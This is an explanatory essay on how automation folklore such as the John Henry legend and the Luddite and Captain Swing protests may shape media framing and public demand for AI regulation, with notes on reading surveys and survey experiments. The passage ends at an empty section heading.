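# Automation folklore, media framing and public demand for AI governance

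## How stories might shape opinion and policy

Automation folklore is the stock of songs, legends and familiar plots through which people have talked about labor-saving machines since the Industrial Revolution. It includes the legend of John Henry, the railroad worker who beats a steam drill and dies; the story of the mob that smashes the looms; and the reassuring tale in which every new machine creates more work than it destroys. These stories still circulate. For example, Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The Legend of John Henry* appeared on December 4, 2026, as part of a labor-folklore mailing. Some economists and media researchers think such recurring stories shape how the public sees progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and how much regulation it wants.

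The boldest claim comes from the economist Shiller (2019), who likens a popular story to an infection in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*. In this account, a story spreads while people pass it on faster than they forget it, and at its peak it changes what people buy, how they vote and then government policy. It fades when people forget it faster than they retell it, and sometimes returns years later in a mutated form. As evidence, Shiller shows that the phrase "technological unemployment" (job loss from machines that save labor faster than new work appears) became more common in books of the 1920s and 1930s, and that "automation" had its own wave in the 1960s. This is good evidence that the story recurs, but weak evidence that it changed votes or laws, since hard times could have produced both the talk and the policy. Shiller now also worries that millions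 of people acting on gloomy expectations about AI could bring on the job losses they fear, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*.

For AI, a central statement of this view is the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, produced with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It concludes that fictional and factual stories about AI influence the technology's research, reception and regulation. The report is based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, who drew on earlier public disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and it acknowledges that it is not a systematic review. The centre's project page, *AI Narratives*, makes the more cautious claim that talk about a new technology can significantly influence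 its regulation. *Scary Robots*, a study of public responses to AI, says that misplaced hopes or fears could lead to rules that are too lax or too strict. This caution is appropriate because the case so far rests on informed judgment and analogy.

### From a story to a law in five steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain:

1. A story about people and machines circulates.
2. Journalists use the story when they report on AI.
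3. Their audience forms beliefs, for instance that AI will take jobs.
4. People who hold those beliefs want rules.
5. Politicians pass laws, or unions win contract terms, in response.

Every link has to hold, and each can break in its own way.

A legend can survive in songs and classrooms while reporters take their plots from elsewhere. According to Roytburg, Shiller's 2026 essay attributes the current fear to the leaders of the AI companies, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said AI could erase half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and later softened the timeline. If Shiller is right, folklore may add little to forecasts that newspapers would have printed anyway. In a review of Shiller's book on the subject, the British magazine Prospect noted that "automation" or "AI" spiked in newspapers in the 1960s, 1980s, 1990s and 2010s. Those spikes measure attention to a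 topic, but finding out whether the articles contain the old plots requires a content analysis, in which researchers systematically code a large body of texts for stories, topics or tone.

Audiences may not adopt the views they read in the news, and influence may also run from the public to reporters. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, cite a study by Zhou and Moy in which the public's way of describing an issue substantially influenced the news about it. Reporters may be repeating what their readers already think. Experiments also support the idea that stories in general influence beliefs. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the average effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% over one day, and the effect of a story by only 32%. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false numbers left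 little or no trace on beliefs, while false stories left a substantial one. Stories therefore seem to have an advantage in memory, but it is unclear whether that advantage holds for a subject like AI, where people hear rival accounts every week.

People who believe a story about AI may not go on to want rules for it. Someone who expects AI to cut jobs may instead want retraining, a stronger union, or nothing from the government at all. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers about the European Union's AI rules, found that people who were interested in AI and actively searched for information were more aware of the rules, but this did not translate directly into support for them. Support depended much more on whether respondents thought existing regulation was adequate. The analysis used a Bayesian network, which maps how answers depend statistically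 on one another, so it cannot prove what caused the pattern. Still, a gap like this could let stories change what people believe about AI without increasing demand for regulation.

Politicians can ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue, and they can act on a story without any public involvement. *Stories to Work By*, a 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that many policymakers believe technological progress inevitably hurts ordinary workers, and therefore overlook policies that would give workers more power. Its counterexamples to that belief are railroad firemen, whose unions protected their jobs with strict seniority rules, and telephone operators, whose numbers rose for decades while the exchanges automated. On this account, a gloomy story leads to fewer rules. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, by the journalist Brian Merchant (2026), argues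 that the story about runaway superintelligence is beating its rivals in politics and leaving the largest AI companies well placed to profit. It matters which story politicians accept, because extinction and layoffs call for quite different laws.

### Narrative and frame

A narrative is a story with characters, a conflict and an outcome that suggests who is to blame and what should be done. *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018) lists four elements of stories in policy debates: a setting, characters (typically victims, villains and heroes), a plot, and a moral, which is often the policy the teller favors. To count as a policy narrative, a story needs only one character and some reference to public policy. In a human-against-machine story, one person's contest with a machine stands for the fate of a trade or of humanity. This plot distinguishes it from other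 narratives, but *A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework* (*Policy & Politics*, 2025) reports that studies in this tradition examine characters consistently and make much less use of plot. Researchers know a fair amount about who is cast as the villain, but less about how the contest itself affects an audience.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. Most definitions go back to *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in which to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A given text may not include all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which certain foreign events, such as civil wars, were the problem, communist rebels were the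 cause, the rebels were judged to be atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was to back the other side.

Entman also located frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture, which he described as the stock of commonly invoked frames. On this view, folklore is part of the cultural stock, and the five-step chain traces one route from the culture through communicators and texts to receivers. But he warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because salience depends on both the text and the reader's existing beliefs. Readers may notice an idea mentioned once in an obscure spot if it fits what they already believe, and may miss one that is heavily emphasized.

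A hypothetical case shows the difference between a frame and a story. Suppose an insurance company replaces 200 claims handlers with software. One newspaper frames the event as a matter of fairness, and its story has victims (the handlers), a villain (the chief executive) and a moral (pass a law requiring a year's notice). Another frames it as a matter of efficiency, so the chief executive is probably the hero and the moral is to keep regulators out. Wolton, Crow and Heikkila (2022), in *Stepping Forward*, describe frames as the "bones" of a story, which limit the characters and solutions that will fit. They used software to code 5,708 state and local news articles about hydraulic fracturing, the technique for extracting shale oil and gas, and found that characters' roles and the proposed solutions differed significantly with the frame.

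The newspapers could also change readers' minds about the insurer without any framing. Readers who did not know about the layoffs learn a new fact, and a reasonable person may change an opinion because of it. If the paper keeps the layoffs on its front page for two weeks, readers may start to rank AI higher among the country's problems, whatever angle the articles take. Media researchers call this agenda setting. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish it from framing, which concerns how people think about an issue rather than whether they think about it.

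Framing in its pure form keeps the facts fixed. Entman cites the best-known demonstration, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

A framing effect is the change in opinion that comes from seeing one frame instead of another, or instead of none. Few studies of news stories separate this effect from the effect of differences in content. Scheufele and Tewksbury object that many "framing" experiments compare articles on different subjects, such as financial risks and social consequences. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that the concept, used so broadly, covers a wide range of media effects and explains almost nothing. The problem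 applies to stories about AI because an article about a worker who loses to a machine will nearly always contain facts that its comparison text lacks. Researchers who report a framing effect should be able to show that readers did not also learn something new.

Researchers use "salience" in two senses. For Entman, it means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. In the study of elections, it means how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, for example when they vote. Only the electoral sense matters for whether a politician has a reason to respond.

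### Five questions a poll might ask

Reports on public opinion about AI often combine attitudes that should be kept separate. For example, automation anxiety, the worry that machines will take jobs, can be about one's own job or other people's. The sample questions below are illustrations.

| What the question measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Worry about one's own job | How worried are you that AI will cost you your job in the next five years? |
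| Worry about jobs in general | Will AI leave more jobs for people, fewer jobs, or about the same number? |
| Demand for regulation | Should the government have more rules for AI, fewer, or about as many as now? |
| Salience | Which one issue will matter most to you in the next election? |
| Mobilization | In the past year, have you signed a petition, gone on strike, given money or joined a protest because of AI? |

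A tenured teacher could, without contradiction, feel secure in their own job, expect fewer jobs overall, want more rules for AI, name health care as the most important issue, and take no action on any of these opinions. Quinnipiac University's polling institute has asked Americans about jobs in general, and by Roytburg's account, 70% in March 2026 expected fewer. That figure alone doesn't show how many fear for their own jobs or how many would do anything about it. Mobilization means acting on an opinion by voting, signing, striking, donating or protesting. It is the hardest of the five to measure in a survey, since people misremember what they did and overstate it.

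The share of people who say they want more government rules for AI also depends on how the analyst counts them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, records support on a numerical scale and then separately models the chance that a respondent answers 5 or higher. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would increase the share counted as in favor, even if no one changed their mind. Question wording has a similar effect. Entman imagines an issue that wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval depending on which of three frames the question uses, and sees no neutral way to decide which figure is the public's real view.

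### How to read a survey experiment

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different texts or images and compares their answers. Suppose a polling firm randomly splits 2,000 adults into two equal groups. The control group answers a question about AI regulation. The other group first reads an article about a warehouse where robots have replaced the night shift, then answers the same question. If 60% of the control group and 65% of the readers want more regulation, the effect of the article is the difference, 5 percentage points.

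Some of that difference may be luck, since two random groups would rarely give exactly the same answer even if both had read nothing. The standard error measures how much luck to expect:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0216, or about 2.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.8 to 9.2 points. If the firm repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so a researcher would call the result statistically significant. But it is wide enough to include both an article that barely matters and one that moves nearly one reader in ten. With 500 people per group, the same 5-point gap would have an interval from about −1 to 11 and would no longer be statistically significant. Even with 1,000 per group, a true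 effect of 5 points would fail to reach significance in more than a third of attempts, so a single study that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that there is none.

The meaning of the 5 points also depends on what the control group saw and when respondents answered. Here the control group saw nothing, so the effect combines the influence of the story with that of learning that robots replaced a night shift. A control group that read the same facts as a dry list would isolate the effect of the storytelling. Timing matters because most respondents answer minutes after reading. If opinions on regulation faded the way beliefs did in the memory experiments, which is very uncertain, the 5 points would fall to 3.4 by the next day.

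The random split makes the two groups comparable. They should resemble each other in age, politics, occupation and every other trait, measured or not, apart from chance differences that the standard error already covers. A correlation between news use and opinion has no such protection. Suppose 70% of people who regularly read about AI want more rules, against 55% of everyone else. That gap is three times as large as the one in the experiment but much less informative. Worried people may seek out news about AI, in which case the opinion came before the reading. Or age may explain the gap, since support for regulation rises with age in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* and older people tend to follow the news more closely. The gap could then appear even if no article ever persuaded anyone. Analysts can adjust for age, but not for things the survey never asked about, such as having a cousin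 who lost a job to a chatbot.

Surveying the same people more than once gives somewhat stronger evidence of media influence than a single survey, because it tracks how each person's views change. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a nationally representative American panel from 2020. Following technology news predicted how people's support for AI changed over time. It also predicted describing AI in hopeful terms, as social progress, and in fearful ones, as a Pandora's box. However, people who follow technology news may already have been changing their minds about AI for reasons unrelated to the news.

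## John Henry and the steam drill

The legend of John Henry is the best-known American story of a human competing against a machine. He was a steel driver, a laborer who hammered a steel drill into rock so that a crew could pack the hole with explosives and blast out a railroad tunnel. A partner, the shaker, held the drill and turned it between blows. In the ballad, the crew's boss, called the "captain," brings in a steam-powered drill, and John Henry vows to die with his hammer in his hand before he lets the machine beat him. He drills 14 feet while the machine drills nine, then collapses and dies.

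### The ballad and its variants

Many versions begin with John Henry as a baby on a parent's knee, predicting that the hammer will kill him. He beats the steam drill "in most versions", according to *John Henry*, an entry in the Ballad Index, a reference catalogue of traditional songs. Many versions continue past his death to a burial and a grieving wife, often named Polly Ann, who in some versions drives steel herself.

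The sociologist Guy Johnson, who gathered songs and testimony in the 1920s, also found endings in which John Henry's death does not depend on a steam drill. In *On the Trail of John Henry*, Johnson (1929) reported versions in which a partner's hammer kills John Henry, by accident or out of a grudge, and a ballad in which a train cuts off his head. A woman in Summerville, Georgia, sent a story in which John Henry shoots a cruel boss, goes to prison for life, and dies of an illness. Johnson still found that most Black Americans he heard from agreed on the core story, in which a steel driver beats the drill and dies in a railroad tunnel.

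In other versions, John Henry's quarrel is with the captain. Hauser's online study of the lyrics, *John Henry*, identified 12 "rebel" versions that alter the famous vow. In some, John Henry vows to die before he lets "you" beat him down, and in others before he works "from sun to sun". In 11 more "complaint" versions he objects to his pay or treatment, and in six of those he quits for better wages on another railroad. Hauser acknowledges that "beat" could mean either defeat or strike, so some of the rebel verses may be about the race against the drill. The set also mixes periods, from texts printed in the 1920s to an album by the English actor Hugh Laurie. But most of the rebel verses came from Black singers, and under Jim Crow a Black man who spoke this way to a white boss took a serious risk.

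The earliest known printed record dates from 1909, when college student Louise Rand Bascom published a couplet from the North Carolina mountains in the *Journal of American Folklore*. It describes a hard-working man who "died with his hammer in his hand", and doesn't mention a steam drill. Garon's *John Henry*, a guide for book collectors, traces the printings that followed. Eight stanzas from Kentucky appeared in 1913, and a fairly full text that Josiah Combs had collected around 1909 wasn't printed until 1925. A song sheet signed "W. T. Blankenship" may be older, but experts' guesses at its date range from about 1900 to the 1920s. The tunnels linked to John Henry date from the early 1870s and the late 1880s, so singers had between two and four decades to change the story before its first known printing.

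### The search for a real John Henry

Johnson and his rival Louis Chappell, an English professor at West Virginia University, settled on the Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia, which the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway (C&O) built in the early 1870s. They relied on songs that name the tunnel and on what old men remembered half a century later. Garst, in *On the Trail of the Real John Henry*, counted about a dozen informants who had worked on Big Bend or the nearby Lewis Tunnel. About half placed John Henry at Big Bend, while some of the others insisted he had never been there. One man said he had seen part of the contest, looking in only occasionally while he carried water and steel.

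Some evidence about the drill also counts against the Big Bend theory. Three C&O engineers said there were no steam drills at Big Bend, and an 1893 engineering book lists the tunnel as hand-drilled. A company agent could have brought a machine for a trial, as more than one informant recalled. Such a trial might have left no record, so the theory is hard to confirm or refute.

Brett Williams, who published a book-length guide to the research in 1983, nevertheless concludes in the West Virginia Encyclopedia that a man like John Henry did beat the steam drill. Williams draws on Johnson, Chappell and other historical records, and accepts that scholars cannot know the real outline of John Henry's life. The claim requires only that a strong hammer team once outdrilled an early machine, so it can be defended without identifying the man or his grave. Steam drills were unreliable in 1871, and the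 contractors at Lewis Tunnel eventually abandoned them and finished by hand. A human victory is therefore plausible, but no one has found an account of the contest written at the time.

#### The convict at Lewis Tunnel

The historian Scott Nelson made the most famous recent identification of John Henry in *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006). Jennifer Howard described his research in a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article, reprinted in Educational CyberPlayGround's *John Henry Folktales in the Classroom*. Nelson found a prisoner named John William Henry in the records of the Virginia State Penitentiary. Henry was 19, from New Jersey and just over five feet tall, and had entered in November 1866 to serve ten years for housebreaking and larceny. The prison leased him to the C&O in 1868. Engineering records once believed lost in a fire turned up in Cleveland and showed that convicts and steam drills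 worked side by side at Lewis Tunnel in Virginia.

The link to the song is a verse in which people take John Henry to "the white house" and bury him in the sand, where passing locomotives salute him. Nelson noticed that an old postcard of the penitentiary showed a white building beside a railroad. Workers had dug up nearly 300 skeletons on the site in the early 1990s.

These records put a man with the right name in a tunnel with steam drills, but Garst points out that nothing shows he drove steel, let alone raced a machine. No song, legend or witness places John Henry at Lewis Tunnel. The white house verse appears in only eight of the 58 independent versions that Garst checked, and eight others give a different burial place. Nelson replies that Americans did not commonly call the president's home the White House until after 1901, so an older song must have meant some other building. But Garst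 knows of no version that definitely predates about 1912, so a singer could have added the line after the name became common.

Nelson and Garst also disagree about whether the body would have gone back to Richmond. The railroad's contractors owed $100 for each prisoner they failed to return, and Nelson infers that they shipped back the dead to avoid the charge. Garst thinks the clause concerned living prisoners. Nelson's argument that the name was rare is not very strong either. He counts fewer than 20 Black men called John Henry in the 1870 census, but Johnson had found 11 in a list of free Black heads of families from 1830, when most Black Americans were enslaved. The bones are unlikely to settle the matter. They are held at the Smithsonian, and an anthropologist there does not believe anyone could identify John Henry from them.

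#### Rock dust

Nelson also disputes how the tunnel workers died. In William & Mary's *Q&A with Nelson*, he attributes the deaths to acute silicosis, a disease in which inhaled rock dust destroys the lungs. He says crews could have kept the dust down by wetting the drill, but did not. He blames the steam drills for the dust in that interview, but blames the explosives in a radio interview, BackStory's *Segment from Too Good To Be True?*. Both could have contributed.

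The prison's own figures show a very high death rate. Forty-eight Black convicts died in 1872, nearly a tenth of the penitentiary's population, and the surgeon attributed more than half of the deaths to railway work. That is at least 25 deaths, or roughly 7% of the 380 Black convicts leased to the C&O in 1871–72. The surgeon also listed accidents, overwork and malnutrition among the causes. Nelson's claim that nearly everyone forced to work on the tunnels died within five or six years goes well beyond these numbers, although they may leave out men who fell ill later. The dust explains why a tunnel worker would die young, but it is not evidence that one of them raced a drill.

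#### The Alabama claim

Garst, a retired chemistry professor, places the race near Leeds, Alabama, where the Columbus & Western Railway bored tunnels through Oak and Coosa Mountains in 1887–88. His candidate is John Henry Dabney, a formerly enslaved man from Mississippi. In Garst's account, John Henry followed the railroad's chief engineer, Captain Frederick Dabney, to Alabama, and the captain bet a drill salesman that John Henry could beat the machine. C. C. Spencer wrote to Johnson from Utah that he had seen the race when he was about 14. Other informants separately mentioned a Dabney or the same mountains, the local legend is strong, and steam drills did bore the Coosa tunnel.

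The testimony is richer than anything from Lewis Tunnel, and the Ballad Index's editor finds the case compelling. But the informants were recalling events from 40 or more years earlier, and the local legend first appeared in print in 1930. There is also little documentary evidence. Census entries show a Henry Dabney in Mississippi, working on a farm in 1870, but they don't show that he worked in an Alabama tunnel.

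Garst's dating shows how a coincidence can seem to be stronger evidence than it is. Spencer gave the date as September 20, 1882. Garst moved it to 1887, the only year in which the railroad was under construction in September, and noted that September 20, 1887 was a Tuesday, the day John Henry dies in one version of the ballad. A random date has a one-in-seven chance of falling on a Tuesday, so Garst first put the probability that the date was right at six in seven, or 86%. He later withdrew this reasoning, which confuses the chance of a match if the story is false with the chance that the story is false given a match. Suppose the date had a 10% chance of being right before anyone checked the calendar. A match would raise that to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/7), or about 44%. Even this is generous, since Garst could choose among many versions of the song.

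### How the meaning changed

Some of the songs are warnings against imitating John Henry. In the hammer songs, which crews sang to time their blows, the singer says that this hammer killed John Henry but won't kill him. Nelson thinks crews sang them slowly to hold down the pace of work. In Mississippi John Hurt's "Spike Driver Blues" (1928), the singer sends the hammer back to the captain and leaves. An early verse quoted in Current Affairs' *John Henry and the Divinity of Labor* says more bluntly that John Henry "hammered his fool self to death".

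The race against the steam drill was in the John Henry song early, though some singers left it out. Fiddlin' John Carson's "John Henry Blues", recorded in 1924, includes the drill and the score of 14 feet to nine, as the verses in The Christian Science Monitor's *Steel-drivin' man* show. *The Meaning of the John Henry Story*, from The Celestial Monochord, is therefore only partly right. It reports little support in 1920s recordings for the man-against-machine reading its writer learned in childhood, and suggests that the postwar suburbs may have emphasized that reading.

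Nelson describes a series of new uses for the song. Carson's audience included Southerners who had moved from the countryside to mill towns, where employers were making each worker tend more looms. The musicologist Charles Seeger helped turn the song into a Communist Party organizing tool, with John Henry as a hero who dies fighting capital. In the 1940s the US government broadcast it to troops and resistance fighters in Europe as evidence of racial unity. It also spread through public schools in the 1950s and 1960s. In a Monitor article for young readers, the song's message is that people can accomplish anything they set their minds to.

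By the 1960s some people were embarrassed by this obedient striver. Nelson told Studio 360's *John Henry* (2015) that they looked down on John Henry as an "Uncle Tom", a Black man always willing to do what the white man wants. The criticism fits the schoolroom hero much better than the John Henry of Hauser's rebel verses, who threatens his captain. In 1972 a statue went up above the Big Bend Tunnel with a placard asking God's help to "respect the great and the strong and be of service to others". The Current Affairs essay objects that the placard treats dying for an employer's project as a service.

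Writers on AI have continued to disagree about the moral:

- **Resist:** MHS Marquee's *Ballad of John Henry* (2025) treats the legend as a rebuke to people who accept human inferiority to machines. It also claims that the story has stayed remarkably consistent for 150 years, which the variants contradict.
- **Trust your craft:** Hohler (2025), in *Modern John Henry*, contrasts a skilled driver, who reads the rock and adjusts, with a drill that cannot. He thinks the AI tools sold to businesses are usually just as inflexible.
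- **Stop racing:** Route Fifty's *I stopped being John Henry* (2026) compares him to office workers who redo an AI agent's proposal by hand to prove that theirs is better. It puts his winning margin at nine feet of tunnel, but in the ballad the margin is five feet, and of drilled hole.
- **Expect a long struggle:** Blankenhorn (2026), in *AI's Place in the Post-Industrial Revolution*, recalls that it took a century of conflict to settle who would benefit from industrial machines, and hopes people can learn from that.

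A columnist for What's Up Newp, a Rhode Island news site, put the question to ChatGPT. Its answer favored learning to use the new tools over competing with them, and added that societies have better options than John Henry had, without naming any. These pieces show that some people writing about AI still use the legend, but they are too few to show how often it shapes news coverage.

### The plot as an argument

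The standard plot has one worker, one measure of output, a moral victory and a death, and each affects what a listener is likely to conclude about machines and work.

John Henry represents all steel drivers, although he is the best of them. A contractor deciding whether to buy a drill cares more about how much ordinary workers can drill over many months. If the champion drills 14 feet in a shift, the machine nine, and an average driver seven, the champion wins the race, but the contractor still has good reason to buy the machine. The reverse happened at Lewis Tunnel, where the contractors gave up on steam drills without any recorded race. A contest between a champion and a machine is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to a trade.

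Depth of hole is also a narrow measure of the work because it leaves out safety and price. The C&O paid about 25 cents a day for a leased convict, while the usual wage at Big Bend was $1.25, according to a 1957 state archives press release. The comparison is rough because it covers two different tunnels and leaves out the cost of feeding and guarding prisoners. Still, a free steel driver probably had as much to fear from leased convicts, whose labor cost a fifth as much, as from an unreliable steam drill. The $100 charge for a missing prisoner equaled 400 days of lease payments, so the contract gave the contractor a financial reason to prevent escapes. It gave him much less reason to keep the men healthy, particularly if returning a body was enough to avoid the charge.

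The owner of the drill is also missing. The captain appears in the ballad, but usually as the man John Henry boasts to, and the opponent is the machine. In the rebel versions, changing "that steam drill" to "you" is enough to make the employer the villain and the dispute about power at work instead of mechanical speed.

The standard plot also leaves out strikes and the law, though both are in the historical record. A listener who knows only the ballad would not learn that anyone had tried a collective response. A World Socialist Web Site review of Nelson's book (2007) recounts that Black and white workers struck over low pay, long hours and the danger of blasting, and that the railroad then turned to convicts. Strikes, escapes and reported "mutinies" followed. Reformers who had approved of prison labor changed their minds when they saw the results.

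Whether the legend supports regulation, individual effort or resignation depends on which part of it a listener takes as the lesson.

The song's case for regulation rests on John Henry's death. If the strongest man in the trade can beat the machine only by killing himself, then no worker can solve the problem alone, and workers need protection that does not depend on strength. The folklorist Norm Cohen, as Garon reports, read the song as a protest against society's indifference to displaced workers more than against industry itself. The history supports regulation more strongly than the ballad does, because rules requiring wet drilling or banning convict leases would have addressed known causes of harm. But listeners have to supply those rules themselves. Seeger and the Communist Party could use the song to recruit workers because organizers were there to explain what to do next.

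The case for individual effort rests on John Henry's victory. He keeps his word, wins by a clear margin and shows that the machine's owner underestimated him. In versions where Polly Ann takes over the hammer, his example outlives him. The story offers a serious message about dignity to workers whom others regard as replaceable, which helps explain why Black singers and teachers kept it alive. But the effort that wins the race also kills him, so he is a poor model for a working life.

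The case for resignation rests on the baby's prophecy and on what happens after the race. John Henry knows from the start how he will die, and his victory does not stop other railroads from buying steam drills. Route Fifty draws the practical conclusion that people should stop competing where the machine is strongest. In the hammer songs, by contrast, the singer rejects the job's terms and walks away, and in several complaint versions John Henry leaves for a better-paying railroad. Quitting is a form of resistance when another employer is hiring, but it offers much less protection when every employer is buying the same machine.

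On balance, the standard plot suggests effort or resignation more naturally than regulation, because John Henry acts alone in it. A survey experiment could test this. One group would read the usual vow against the drill and another the rebel vow against the captain, and both would then answer questions about employers, unions and AI laws. The two verses differ by only a few words and contain no facts about AI, so a difference between the groups' answers would be unusually clean evidence of a framing effect.

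## Luddites, Captain Swing and the word "Luddite"

Unlike John Henry, who faces the machine alone, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 acted in groups. They invented a leader, General Ludd, whose name survives in "Luddite", an insult for people who fear technology. In some districts they were protesting mainly about pay, quality and hiring, and in others about labor-saving machines.

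### What the Luddites broke and what they spared

The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-powered machines called stocking frames. William Lee had invented the stocking frame more than 200 years earlier, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*. Most knitters rented their frames and earned a set price per piece from merchants known as hosiers. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes how hosiers pushed piece rates down as the market declined, and how some of them began using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings. Women and apprentices could make these "cut-ups" with little training, and the knitters thought such poor goods would ruin the trade.

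In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold disabled some frames by pulling out parts called jack-wires. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches and promised to return them if the hosiers behaved. The hosiers refused, and on the night of March 11 a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers condemned the attacks but recommended paying the "old prices" for properly made stockings. The peace mostly held until trade worsened in the autumn. At Bulwell in November, a hosier's defenders shot one attacker dead. The others forced their way in and destroyed every wide frame and the household furniture, but did not touch the standard frames.

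The knitters were not always so selective. Later they broke some standard frames whose owners paid reduced wages or employed women. A reward poster from January 1812, in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, describes an attack on five frames that were all working at full price. The men who worked them signed a statement that they had no complaint against their master. The Nottingham magistrate Robert Baker also knew of attacks he could find no motive for, but he told the government that resentment of hosiers who paid less than the going price had been "the leading feature", and that the frame breakers seldom touched other property.

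In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, skilled men who finished woolen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy shears, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job with less labor. One letter writer demanded that an owner pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" and did not offer to let him keep them in return for higher wages. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, but food riots and radical politics were at least as prominent.

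### Old rules, a new bill and the gallows

The framework knitters believed the law was on their side. In 1663 Charles II had granted their company a charter, which they read as allowing only stockings knitted in one piece. The charter also authorized the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". The knitters' belief had some basis, since Binfield (2004) notes in *Luddites and Luddism* that the company had won a court case as recently as 1808 against a man who set up in the trade without being a member. A knitters' declaration of January 1812 went much further and treated the charter as overriding an act of Parliament.

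Workers in the woolen trades had relied on Tudor statutes that banned the gig mill, a machine for raising the surface of cloth, and restricted the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. Parliament repealed these rules in 1809. Weavers sent petitions, one with a reported 130,000 signatures, without success.

In 1812 the knitters tried Parliament again. Gravenor Henson and a committee of framework knitters lobbied for more than five months for a bill to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected it in one afternoon, according to the debate reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). Lord Lauderdale objected that the bill interfered in wage bargains and banned a cheap stocking that customers wanted. He said a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss their workers whenever trade was slack. The prime minister,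 Lord Liverpool, recommended *laisser faire* and added that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. His remark about machinery had some relevance, since a ban on cut-ups would have idled some wide frames, but he was responding to a bill about wages and product standards as if the knitters had asked Parliament to abolish machines.

Parliament had already responded to the violence in March 1812, when UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* set the death penalty for destroying stocking or lace frames. The maximum had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The act also required anyone who kept someone else's frame at home to report damage to the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, as History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech* recounts. A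 later *Frame Breaking Act* repealed the measure in December 1813, and UK Parliament's *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames* brought back the death penalty in 1817.

The government also sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Spain and Portugal in 1808, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952). In Yorkshire, Luddites lost two men in a failed attack on a defended mill, then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813, 17 men were hanged after trials before a special court at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The 1812 Act covered only the stocking and lace trades, so the Yorkshire prosecutors had to use other capital laws, such as the law against murder. The main wave was over by the end of 1812, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes partly to the repression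 and partly to a better economy.

### The invented leaders

Ned Ludd was probably never a real person. In the story, he is an apprentice in Leicester who knits too loosely. His superior tells him to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the frame, but he takes the order literally and flattens the mechanism with a hammer. Randall thinks the choice of such an unheroic figure shows that the knitters could laugh at themselves. By the end of 1811 they were calling him a general and a king.

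In "General Ludd's Triumph", a ballad of that winter, the singer tells listeners to forget Robin Hood. The general is angry only at wide frames and at employers who cut the old prices, and the frames are condemned by "unanimous vote of the Trade". The song has a hero, villains and a remedy, which is to restore the old prices and stop using the wide frames, whereas the ballad of John Henry offers no remedy.

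The name also let protesters state terms by letter without exposing a negotiator to arrest by the magistrates. "Ned Lud's Proclamation" of December 1811 threatened death to anyone who informed on the frame breakers. Navickas (2005) argues in *The search for 'General Ludd'* that the myth connected protesters in different regions and trades who had little organization in common. The authorities believed the myth too. Spies went looking for the general, and one militiaman reported seeing him with a pike and an unnaturally white face. Captain Raynes, an officer stationed near Manchester, concluded that the boldest man in each district took the title.

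Newspapers spread the name well beyond the textile districts of the Midlands and North. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a letter from "E. LUD" demanding better pay and cheaper grain. The writer was a 15-year-old employee, and the judge at his trial blamed the press. This looks like an early example of folklore reaching an audience through the news, although the boy may have borrowed only the signature, since he would have known about low wages and expensive bread without reading a newspaper.

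Farm laborers also protested in the name of an invented leader in 1830. The riots began in Kent on August 24, when a gang broke a threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Letters signed "Swing" appeared only in October, after magistrates had started making arrests. The signature soon spread across southern England, and the press worried that a real Captain Swing might be in command. But protesters in East Anglia, who had their own memories of riots in 1816 and 1822, broke threshing machines that autumn and hardly used the name. So the story may have helped the protests spread, but people did not need it to revolt.

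### What drove the machine breakers

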